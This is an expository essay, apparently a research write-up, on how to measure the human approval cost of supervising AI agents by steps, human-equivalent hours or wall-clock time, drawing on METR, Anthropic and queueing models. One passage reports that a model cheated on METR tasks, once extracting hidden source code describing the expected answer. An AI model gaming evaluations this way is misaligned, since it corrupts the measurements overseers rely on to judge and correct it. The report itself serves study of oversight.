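The extra time per step is the difference between the average time and the time the agent needs to do every step once, divided by the number of steps. This assumes that the simulated agent kept exactly to its set time per step. With intermediate checks, the three values are within about 25% of one another, although the tasks differ by a factor of two in number of steps and in seconds per step. With a check only at the end, the extra time per step is about 50% higher for shopping than for the other two tasks, probably because repeating a shopping step takes twice as long. Steps work fairly well as a unit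 here, but three tasks with planted errors are a small sample.

The separate parameters show how comparable steps are across domains. A 16-step game of Overcooked and an 8-step shopping trip have almost the same chance of an error-free run, because the game's steps are simpler and less likely to fail. Assuming one success rate for all steps would lead to far more expected errors in the longer task. The time needed to check after every step also differs. Even if users took 10 seconds to confirm and 3 to inspect in all three domains, the formula would give 14.7 seconds per step for shopping, 12.3 for image editing and 11.7 for Overcooked.

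Step counts can therefore share an exponent across kinds of task, but each kind needs its own coefficient, estimated from a few timed runs. Within one kind, assuming a constant time per step looks reasonable. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that web agents worked at a constant pace on a task unless someone interrupted them.

In the full model, each step can have its own success rate and times. Zhou and colleagues kept these constant within each domain, partly because the actions there were fairly uniform and partly because mixed values would have made the comparison noisy. If the rates and times do vary from step to step within a run, the number of steps $N$ no longer determines the cost by itself, and the cost has to be summed over the individual steps.

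### A step can be a click or a whole program

The main objection to counting steps is that the same work can be divided into very different numbers of steps. A shopping agent in the experiment types an item's name into the search bar, finds the cheapest offer and adds it to the cart in three separate steps. A hypothetical second agent could write one short program that does all of this for ten items and run it in a single tool call. The number of steps would fall from 30 to 1, though the order would be the same and a careful reviewer would have to read the whole program before approving it. An agent can also hand a large part of the task to a sub-agent, which may also appear as one call in the first agent's log.

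Even without such extremes, the count depends on the surrounding software. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares two programs that use a language model to fix bugs in code. It gives an average of 33 steps for SWE-agent and 13 for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of finding the fault, patching it and testing the patch. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that SWE-agent usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands, another coding agent. SWE-agent's failed runs were 12.6% to 18.5% longer than its successful ones, compared with 31.0% to 82.5% for OpenHands. Smaller steps raise the count, but the study suggests they also reduce the damage each wrong step does.

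One reply is to count only gated actions, meaning those that need human approval. When a program performs many operations in one call, individual operations can still require approval. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, a guide to the company's agent software, describes a mode in which the agent writes code and the developer can require approval for a single call to an outside service within that code. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar option for sub-agents, in which the developer can require approval for the call that starts the sub-agent, for the tools it uses, or for both, and all the requests appear in the main run. If the ten-item program needs approval each time it adds something to the cart, it has ten gated actions, the same number as an agent that adds the items by clicking and needs approval for each one.

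Counting gated actions also removes the share $s$ from the formula. With $g = ns$ gated actions, the cost of approval is $g(r + wd)$. Having an agent read files in smaller pieces then no longer lowers the apparent cost, because it increases $n$ but not $g$.

There is a published model that counts this way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that can either search for missing information or put a question to a person, and its objective adds up four costs:

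$$\sum_i w_i C_i + \sum_i c_i N^S_i + \sum_i \kappa_i N^Q_i + \eta N^H$$

Task $i$ takes $C_i$ periods to complete, and each period of delay costs $w_i$. The agent makes $N^S_i$ searches, each costing $c_i$ in computing and tool use, and submits $N^Q_i$ questions, each costing $\kappa_i$ for the interruption. Across all tasks the person gives $N^H$ answers, each costing $\eta$ for the time it takes to respond. A question that the agent withdraws before the person answers costs only the interruption. Searches are steps, but they use none of the person's time. As in the study by Pu and colleagues, the agent asks for information, not permission, but the costs of interrupting and answering also apply to a gate.

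Counting gated actions still has weaknesses. A program that edits 50 files on the developer's own machine may never call an outside service, so the gate covers one command however much the program does. The model also assumes that the answer $\eta$ is the same for every question, which a reviewer of a long program would dispute. Approval cost rises with the number of approvals almost by definition, so plotting one against the other shows little except whether the time per approval stays constant. Someone still has to predict how many approvals a new task will need.

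### Failed attempts make a run longer

The other objection is that a struggling agent takes more steps on the same task, as in the twenty-operation task that repeated failures stretch to eighty. In the 2,540 runs collected for *ReCast* (2026), failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for every coding agent it examined, with failed runs taking 14.0% to 111.9% more steps than successful ones, depending on the agent.

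Some of that difference comes from the tasks, because agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps even when an agent succeeds. When *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took about 10% more steps than the ones that failed. Better agents spent more of their steps testing their work. A long run may therefore mean that the task was hard, the agent was careful or the agent was struggling, and the step count alone doesn't show which.

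But it makes no difference to the reviewer why the agent took a step. Suppose 60% of steps need approval, as in the invented repair job, and each approval takes 20 seconds. The twenty-operation run needs 12 approvals and 4 minutes of review, and the eighty-operation run needs 48 approvals and 16 minutes. Review takes 12 seconds per step in both runs. Per operation that the task required, it takes 12 seconds in the first run and 48 in the second. Counting failed attempts makes the step count a poor measure of the task but a better measure of review time, at least as long as a reviewer doesn't approve the fourth attempt at the same command faster than the first.

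Steps can also be defined so that the count measures the task rather than a particular agent's attempt. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent needs to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of 8. An agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part is still doing a short task by this definition. The number can come from an expert's demonstration, a program that solves the task or a formal specification. Khanal and colleagues use a less strict measure for their 396 test tasks. They estimate the number of tool calls in a correct solution and record it separately from the human time, because the two differed considerably between kinds of work in a pilot study.

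When several tasks are combined into one, its intrinsic horizon is the sum of the separate horizons plus the actions needed to switch between tasks and check that one hasn't disturbed another. If the cost of approvals is proportional to steps, splitting a large job into smaller ones therefore changes the predicted cost only by the cost of approving those switching and checking actions.

However, the intrinsic horizon doesn't make steps comparable between kinds of work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* reports that agents that move physical objects may break down after a few actions, while agents on the web can cope with similar numbers, and concludes that no single definition of a long task fits every domain. The intrinsic horizon also leaves out repeated attempts, which still produce approval prompts. To predict the reviewer's workload, an organisation would have to multiply the intrinsic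 horizon by the number of steps its agent usually takes for each necessary one. That factor is 4 in the example of twenty operations that became eighty. It would have to be measured again for every new model and kind of task.

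## The case for human-equivalent hours

A task's length in human-equivalent hours stays the same however an agent performs it, so an organisation can estimate it once and reuse the figure with later models.

Human-equivalent hours let a company compare review time across successive agents. Suppose its reviewers spent 6 minutes per human-equivalent hour on last year's agent and spend 3 on this year's. Supervising the same work now takes half as long. Review time per step could not show this, because it also falls when an agent takes smaller steps.

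Human-equivalent hours also give the cost a natural scale. The reviewer's time and the labour that the agent replaces are both human time, so dividing one by the other gives a share:

$$\text{share} = \frac{G}{60\,h}$$

Here $G$ is the gated cost in minutes and $h$ is the task's length in human-equivalent hours. At 100%, supervision has taken as much time as a person would have needed to do the task, so the agent has saved no time. Approval time per step has no such threshold. In the earlier example with 30-second approvals, models A and B both need 6 seconds of approval per step, so they appear equally demanding to supervise. But A's approvals take 5% of the human time the model replaces, and B's take 1.7%. A manager choosing between the two models needs the second comparison, even though steps are the stable unit in that example.

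### How METR times people and fits a horizon

METR has done the most to turn human time into a measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the original method, which has four stages:

1. Collect tasks that a program can score. The first set had 170, from one second to 30 hours long. A one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia, a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
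2. Time people on the tasks. The testers were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. METR collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours, and its researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no usable attempt.
3. Run each agent about eight times on each task and count every run as a success or a failure, with the pass mark set at human performance.
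4. Fit a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is a logistic function. With $H$ for the model's 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of $h$ human-equivalent hours is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \log_2 (h/H)}}$$

When $h = H$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, gives an average $\beta$ of about 0.6 for these tasks, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, each time the task doubles in length.

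The same curve gives the 80% horizon. With $p$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = 0.6, it is 2.3 doublings below $H$, or about five times shorter. Kwa and colleagues report that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. By this calculation, OpenAI's o3, with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, would have an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is, not how long an agent spends working. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The length of a task is also not just the amount of labour in it. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. A manager who labels a batch of small jobs "forty hours" will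 get the replaced labour right but will expect far too many failures.

The horizon affects gated cost because an agent that fails replaces no labour, although the reviewer has already spent the time. Suppose reviewers spend 3 minutes per human-equivalent hour on every attempt, and a person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. An attempt then costs $0.05h$ hours of review and replaces $ph$ hours of labour on average, so each hour of labour that the agent really replaces costs this much review:

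$$\frac{0.05\,h}{p\,h} = 0.05\left(1 + e^{\beta \log_2 (h/H)}\right)$$

The table works this out for two invented models, with $\beta = 0.6$.

| Task length | Review per attempt | Share of replaced labour, model with a 2-hour horizon | Share of replaced labour, model with an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 6.5% (succeeds 77% of the time) | 5.5% (92%) |
| 2 hours | 6 minutes | 10% (50%) | 6.5% (77%) |
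| 8 hours | 24 minutes | 22% (23%) | 10% (50%) |

Review time per attempt follows the same straight line for both models when plotted against human-equivalent hours, so the unit is stable here. Review time per hour of labour saved still depends on the model, but only through its horizon $H$. An organisation that changes models can therefore keep one curve for review time and update only $H$.

The percentages are averages over many tasks, and on a single task an agent often succeeds every time or fails every time. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail it again on a second run, which needs another round of approvals.

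### Cost per human hour, with computing as the cost

In December 2025, Toby Ord, who proposed the constant-hazard model of agent failure, measured the cost of agents per human-equivalent hour. He defined an agent's "hourly" cost as the price of the computing it uses on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent with a two-hour horizon uses $20 of computing on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in fifteen minutes.

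Ord read the costs off a METR chart of how each agent's horizon grows with its computing budget. At their cheapest points, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), while human engineers cost at least $120 an hour. The hourly cost rose steeply near the limit of what an agent could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord used only part of METR's data, and he suspected the prices for OpenAI's models were too high.

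Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has compared the cost of agents with the cost of people in a similar way, and its ratios do not rise with task length, probably because models succeed only on the cheaper long tasks. The same selection would distort a curve of gated cost. Suppose half of a company's four-hour tasks need 20 approvals and the other half need 60, and the agent succeeds only on the first half. An analyst who counts only successful runs finds 5 approvals per human-equivalent hour. But the reviewers also handled the failed runs, so they gave 80 approvals for every four hours of labour the agent replaced, or 20 per hour.

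A reviewer's time differs from computing in ways that affect the curve. An agent can try repeatedly inside its own workspace, which uses computing but no reviewer time if the rules don't gate those actions. The steep rise in Ord's figures therefore need not appear in approvals unless the extra attempts also produce extra prompts. Computing has also become much cheaper from one generation of models to the next, whereas a minute of a reviewer's attention costs about what it did before. A better model may also save less attention than expected. Thomas Kwa of METR has warned that even if the number of interventions halves, each could take more labour.

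Ord also needed a wage to compare agents with people. Measuring review time avoids the need for prices if the reviewer earns about as much as the person whose work the agent replaces. If a senior engineer at $150 an hour approves work that a junior would have done at $50, review that takes 5% of the junior's hours costs 15% of the junior's wages.

### Trouble with a model's horizon

Most of the published criticism concerns $H$, the number METR assigns to a model. The horizontal axis of a cost curve uses only $h$, the number assigned to a task. An error in $H$ makes a forecast of the agent's success rate unreliable, but it does not change any task's position on the axis.

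METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme case. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same tasks with the same human times.

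Horizons were already imprecise before that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates are steadier in the range that the tasks cover well. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new horizons fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

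METR has since turned to different kinds of tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Models kept improving at work that a program can check but were weaker at work that needed judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

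Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR compared nine benchmarks and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs and web pages. These differences alone don't make human time a bad measure of task length, because a spreadsheet job can take a person ten minutes even if most agents fail at it.

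An hour of computer use may require more human approvals than an hour of programming. The developers of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that misses a button will try again, and if the rules require a person to approve such clicks, each new attempt adds an approval. Human-equivalent hours would then need a separate coefficient for each kind of work, as steps do. Kwa and colleagues found a similar effect among software tasks, where agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length.

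OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that its agents' success varied with both the length and the kind of task. OpenAI sorts research tasks by the human hours it estimates they need. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

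In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks that AI can do. If he is right, a company that uses METR's horizons to forecast its own success rates will be too optimistic. He still measures tasks in human hours, so his argument casts doubt on METR's value for $H$ but not on the unit.

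Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the shape of METR's curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters for the terms of gated cost that depend on mistakes, $R$ and $E$. A 30-minute task may produce hardly more rework than a 3-minute one while needing many more approvals, which is another reason to fit the cost of approvals separately.

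The results from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, are harder to explain. OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. Kwa expected price to track an engineer's hours fairly well, and in a list of the method's limits for METR he says he still doesn't know why it fails to predict success. Perhaps prices reflect urgency or the client's budget more than the amount of work. If so, the result shows only that price is a poor measure of hours. If prices do track hours, then human time doesn't predict success on these jobs, and a time horizon for them would mean little. Neither explanation shows whether expensive jobs need more approvals, which a cost curve depends on.

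### Trouble with a task's label

Errors in $h$ are more serious, because they put the task in the wrong place on the axis. Consistent errors are the mildest. Kwa says that reasonable choices about how to process the human attempts could change the results by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using the arithmetic mean of the attempts would raise the average time by about 25%. If every label is 25% too long and cost is proportional to length, the coefficient falls by 20% and the exponent stays the same. Two companies with different conventions would then disagree about the level of the cost but agree about how it grows with task length.

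A larger problem is that the label depends on whose time it measures. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's labels resemble the contractors' times, because its testers come to each task without background. Suppose a contractor would need four hours for a change, and a maintainer spends 12 minutes approving an agent's work on it. Those 12 minutes are 5% of the contractor's time. But the maintainer could have made the change in 13 to 48 minutes, so approving the agent's work took 25% to 90% as long as doing it.

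The maintainer often reviews the agent's work, so the choice of reference person can determine whether the agent is worth using. A single conversion factor can't correct a mixture of the two kinds of label, because the ratio between them varies more than threefold. An organisation has to choose one reference person, probably whoever would otherwise do the job, and record who that is.

Failed attempts raise a similar difficulty. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on METR's longer tasks succeeded, and METR left the others out of its times because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In its later comparison of domains, METR instead divided OSWorld's human times by the human success rate. If all the failures on the longer tasks were genuine, the same correction would nearly double their typical label, since about 51% of attempts succeeded. The right correction probably lies between no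 change and this near doubling.

Errors that grow or shrink with task length change the exponent. Suppose cost is exactly proportional to human time, but an estimator labels one-hour tasks correctly and 16-hour tasks as 32 hours. A power curve through those two lengths has an exponent of $\log 16 / \log 32 = 0.8$, which understates the cost per hour of supervising long tasks. Such errors occurred on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, where annotators' time estimates fell further below the contractors' times on the easiest tasks than on the others. Kwa and colleagues think this may be why horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

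The labels are also least reliable for long tasks, whose positions on the axis affect the exponent most. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Cotra, who works at METR, says times are guessed more often for long tasks than for short ones.

METR argues that random errors in the labels barely change its trend, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. That argument is much weaker for a company's own cost curve. Suppose each label is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and cost is exactly proportional to the true human time, so the true exponent is 1. If the true lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10,000, an ordinary regression gives an exponent of about 0.94. If they run only from one hour to eight, it gives about 0.43. A company whose tasks are all of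 similar length should therefore not read much into its exponent unless it has timed people on enough tasks to measure the errors in its labels and has corrected for them.

However, timing people takes many hours of work, and the hours grow with the length of the task. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a one-month task, which METR counts as 167 working hours, would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of the human time that went into its entire original set of tasks.

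## The case for wall-clock time

While an agent waits for approval, it takes no steps and its task does not grow in human-equivalent hours. Suppose two agents have each taken six steps on the same task. One took its sixth step a minute ago, and the other has been waiting since yesterday for somebody to answer its request. The two runs are the same in steps and human-equivalent hours, so only elapsed time shows that the second has stalled.

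Waiting is also often the largest part of gated cost. In the invented repair job, the agent waited 30 minutes for approvals that took 2 minutes of the developer's attention. Deadlines are also set in clock time. If a fix has to reach customers by 5 p.m. and the approval comes at 6, the fix is late, however little work was left.

Waiting for approval delays an agent most when nobody is there to answer. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. With manual approval, the agent would probably have stopped soon after 10 and stood idle all night, waiting for an approval that takes a few seconds. Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than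 under the previous default. The post promotes auto mode and gives no method for that figure.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots have measured supervision in elapsed time since the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's neglect time (NT) as how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. It covers choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. The number of robots that one person can operate at once is the fan-out (FO):

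$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

For an AI agent with approval gates, neglect time is the time it works between two requests, and interaction time is the time the reviewer needs for one request. If an agent works for nine minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, it occupies the reviewer for one minute in ten, so she can supervise ten agents.

That works only if the ten agents take turns, with one request arriving every minute. In practice some requests arrive together, and all but one have to wait. The standard queueing formula for machines that share one repairer gives a rough estimate of the wait. It assumes that working and review times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of nine minutes and one minute.

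| Agents | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before she starts on a request | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 minutes | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

With ten agents, a request waits twice as long as the reviewer takes to handle it. Going from ten agents to fifteen adds little more than one working agent. Several studies of operators found that people perform markedly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time, which would limit the reviewer to about seven agents.

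The table also shows a weakness of wall-clock time as a measure of task length. The same agent doing the same work takes 10.5 minutes from one request to the next if the reviewer supervises five agents, and 15.3 minutes, almost 50% longer, if she supervises fifteen.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the fan-out formula:

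$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In a study that measured both, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission. Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, waits in the queue 35.0 seconds, and waits for the operator to notice a problem 263.7 seconds. Together, the two kinds of waiting lasted more than three times as long as the interactions.

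In the harder of the two scenarios, including the waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

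If requests from AI agents waited in the same proportion, the fan-out in the nine-minute example would fall from ten to about three. That is probably too pessimistic, because an agent at a gate can send a notification, whereas the operators had to spot many of the problems themselves. The formula also counts waiting as if it occupied the operator. This suits drones, which may miss a target or fly into danger while they wait, but an agent at a gate can usually wait safely. With the 2-minute average wait of the ten-agent row, the formula gives a fan-out of four, although the reviewer in that row handles every request from all ten agents.

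### A price on each period of delay

The cost formula in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* includes a waiting cost of $w_i$ for each period that task $i$ remains unfinished, as well as fees for questions and answers. All the agents in the model share one person, who is available in each period with probability $v$ and answers at most one question per period. An agent that can only wait therefore waits $1/v$ periods on average, even if no other agent is ahead of it.

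Two such agents that can only get their information from the person delay each other. The extra cost of sharing the person is

$$\frac{\min(w_1, w_2)}{v}$$

because the person should answer the more urgent question first, and the less urgent task then waits another $1/v$ periods. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, sharing costs 2. If the person is available a tenth of the time, it costs 10, although the agents ask the same two questions and get the same two answers.

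The paper also proves a result that counts against measuring supervision by the number of requests. Suppose an agent can keep looking for the information after it has asked, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. In one worked case, this option raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75, yet lowers the total expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55. The agent asks earlier and finishes sooner, which saves 0.75 and exactly offsets the extra fees. It saves another 0.05 by searching less. Counting requests would show only the added burden of supervision, not the lower total cost.

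Most of the paper is about how to schedule the questions. It proves that no rule that ranks tasks by scoring each one separately is always optimal, because adding a third task can change which of the first two the person should answer first. The proposed scheduling rule provably costs at most twice the optimum when only the person can answer the remaining questions. On 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than the average costs of three simple rules.

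In a further experiment, OpenAI's model gpt-6.1-sol did the agents' work on sets of four purchasing tasks, and a script played the person. The agents made no mistakes, so any difference in cost came from the timing of questions, searches and answers. Under the simplest rule, every agent asked its question without searching first. The four submissions at 0.1 each and four answers at 0.5 each cost 2.4, however long the answers took. When the person was always available, the total cost including delay was 13.4, and delay made up 82% of it. When the person was available in a quarter of the periods, the total averaged 42.1 in one series of ten sets and 46.6 in another, and delay made up at least 94%.

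Those shares depend on weights the researchers chose. One period of delay counts twice as much as one answer, and if it counted a hundredth as much, the person's time would dominate. The model also treats availability in each period as independent of the last, whereas people tend to answer several requests in one sitting. On the other hand, its agents can do other parts of their task while a question is pending, whereas an agent at an approval gate normally stops and loses the whole wait.

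### How long Claude Code works without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the best-known measurements of how long agents run. Its durations come from interactive Claude Code sessions, while its figures on irreversible actions and human involvement come from nearly a million API tool calls. The researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

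The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it may have fallen because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

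The rise was smooth across model releases, so the researchers conclude that better models were not the only cause. Experienced users may have come to trust the tool, given it more ambitious tasks or benefited from improvements to the software. The same model can therefore run for 25 minutes at a time in one month and 45 in another.

A 5-minute wait for approval makes a 45-second turn last almost eight times as long, but adds only about a tenth to a 45-minute turn. Most Claude Code turns are short, so if each one needs an approval, a slow reviewer multiplies the elapsed time of most of them.

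Anthropic calls duration an "imperfect proxy" for autonomy, meaning how independently of people an agent works. A more capable model can do the same work faster, and sub-agents can work on parts of it in parallel, so turns become shorter without a loss of autonomy. More ambitious tasks make turns longer. The users and the product were changing at the same time, and the researchers could measure only the combined effect.

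They also warn against comparing their durations with METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take humans. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly 5 hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Using one figure in place of the other on the axis of a cost curve would require a conversion rate.

Researchers also define elapsed time differently. SyFI, a University of Washington atlas of agent logs, measures from the user's message to the agent's final response, including the time that tools take. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies' Claude Code sessions, distinguishes wall minutes, which include idle gaps, from active minutes, in which the software showed some activity. The median session lasted one wall minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94. One of the longest runs took more than three hours because the agent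 was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. In another, the agent ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output.

### Speed, sub-agents and the time of day

Running a model faster shortens elapsed time without changing the work. Anthropic notes that its Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular mode. Suppose the model spends all 4 minutes of the repair job's ungated runtime generating text. In Fast Mode the runtime falls to 1.6 minutes, but the agent still needs six approvals and 2 minutes of the developer's attention. Review time rises from 30 to 75 seconds per minute of runtime, although the model, the task and the reviewer are the same.

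Olsen and Wood found the same effect in *Fan-out*, where people steered simulated robots through mazes in search of targets. In one series they changed only the robots' speed. When the robots moved five times as fast, they ran into obstacles sooner, and the time each one worked after a command fell by 70%. The number of robots that one person kept active fell from 4.4 to 1.6. Olsen and Goodrich point out that simply slowing a robot down increases its neglect time.

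Sub-agents shorten runs in a similar way. If an agent divides 40 minutes of work among four sub-agents working at the same time, the run takes about 10 minutes. The same number of approvals then falls within a quarter of the time, so the sub-agents are more likely to queue for the reviewer.

The time of day matters even more. An agent that asks for approval at 11 a.m. might wait 5 minutes, but at 11 p.m. it might wait until 8 the next morning. Both requests take 10 seconds of the reviewer's attention, but the second run takes about nine hours longer. The nine-hour wait counts as 540 minutes with a delay weight of $w = 1$ and 5.4 minutes with $w = 0.01$, but we can't learn much about the task from either figure.

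### Waiting on both axes

Elapsed time has a more basic problem as the horizontal axis of a cost curve, because the approval delay is part of both the length and the cost. If $U$ is the ungated runtime and $D$ is the waiting at gates, and nothing else about the run changes, then

$$\text{wall-clock time} = U + D, \qquad \text{cost of approvals} = A + wD$$

Adding gates moves a run to the right on the graph as well as upwards.

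Suppose a researcher records many runs of the repair job, each with 4 minutes of ungated runtime and 2 minutes of the developer's attention. The total wait varies from 30 minutes on a quiet day to 300 on a busy one. If delay counts in full, the cost ranges from 32 to 302 minutes and the wall-clock time from 34 to 304. A power curve through those points has an exponent of about 1.02 and fits almost perfectly. The researcher could conclude that supervision costs grow in proportion to task length, although every run was the same task. If delay doesn't count, the cost is 2 minutes for every run and the exponent is zero. Neither exponent measures the effect of task length.

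Putting ungated runtime on the axis removes this circularity, but it is harder to measure. A researcher can subtract the time spent waiting at gates from a run's wall-clock time if the log shows when each request appeared and when it was answered. The result still includes any extra work the agent did because a request was refused. The researcher could instead run the task again without gates in a copy of the environment, but agents often take different routes on a second attempt, and some actions need gates because nobody can copy the systems they affect.

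Olsen and Wood had similar trouble measuring neglect time. They first gave an unsupervised robot a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than those in real use, partly because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and gave shorter goals to robots they didn't trust. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, measured from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command. Activity time more than tripled between the simplest robots and the ones that planned their own path, but the interaction effort calculated from it stayed between 2.8 and 3.1. An agent's unsupervised runtime may likewise overstate how long a person will leave it alone, even without gates.

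Ungated runtime also still depends on the agent's speed. If every run becomes 2.5 times as fast, the exponent $a$ stays the same and the coefficient $c$ rises by a factor of $2.5^a$. A few timed runs at the new speed are enough to correct this. Sub-agents are harder to correct for because large tasks usually have more parts that can be done in parallel than small ones. Suppose review time is proportional to the number of steps $n$, while runtime grows only as $n^{0.7}$ because longer tasks use more sub-agents. Review time then grows as runtime to the power $1/0.7$, or about 1.4. If the developer turns sub-agents off, the exponent returns to 1, although the tasks and the reviewer's work are the same.

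The relation also depends on the kind of work. In the long sessions that Jellyfish Research examined, work on user interfaces and data pipelines lasted long mainly because agents waited for test suites and data-processing jobs. Work on login and access control had the smallest share of idle time. An hour of ungated runtime may therefore consist mostly of the agent's own actions in one kind of work and mostly of a test run in another, and the hour spent mostly on tests will probably need fewer approvals. Counting only active minutes would exclude much of this waiting, but the result would still depend on the model's speed.

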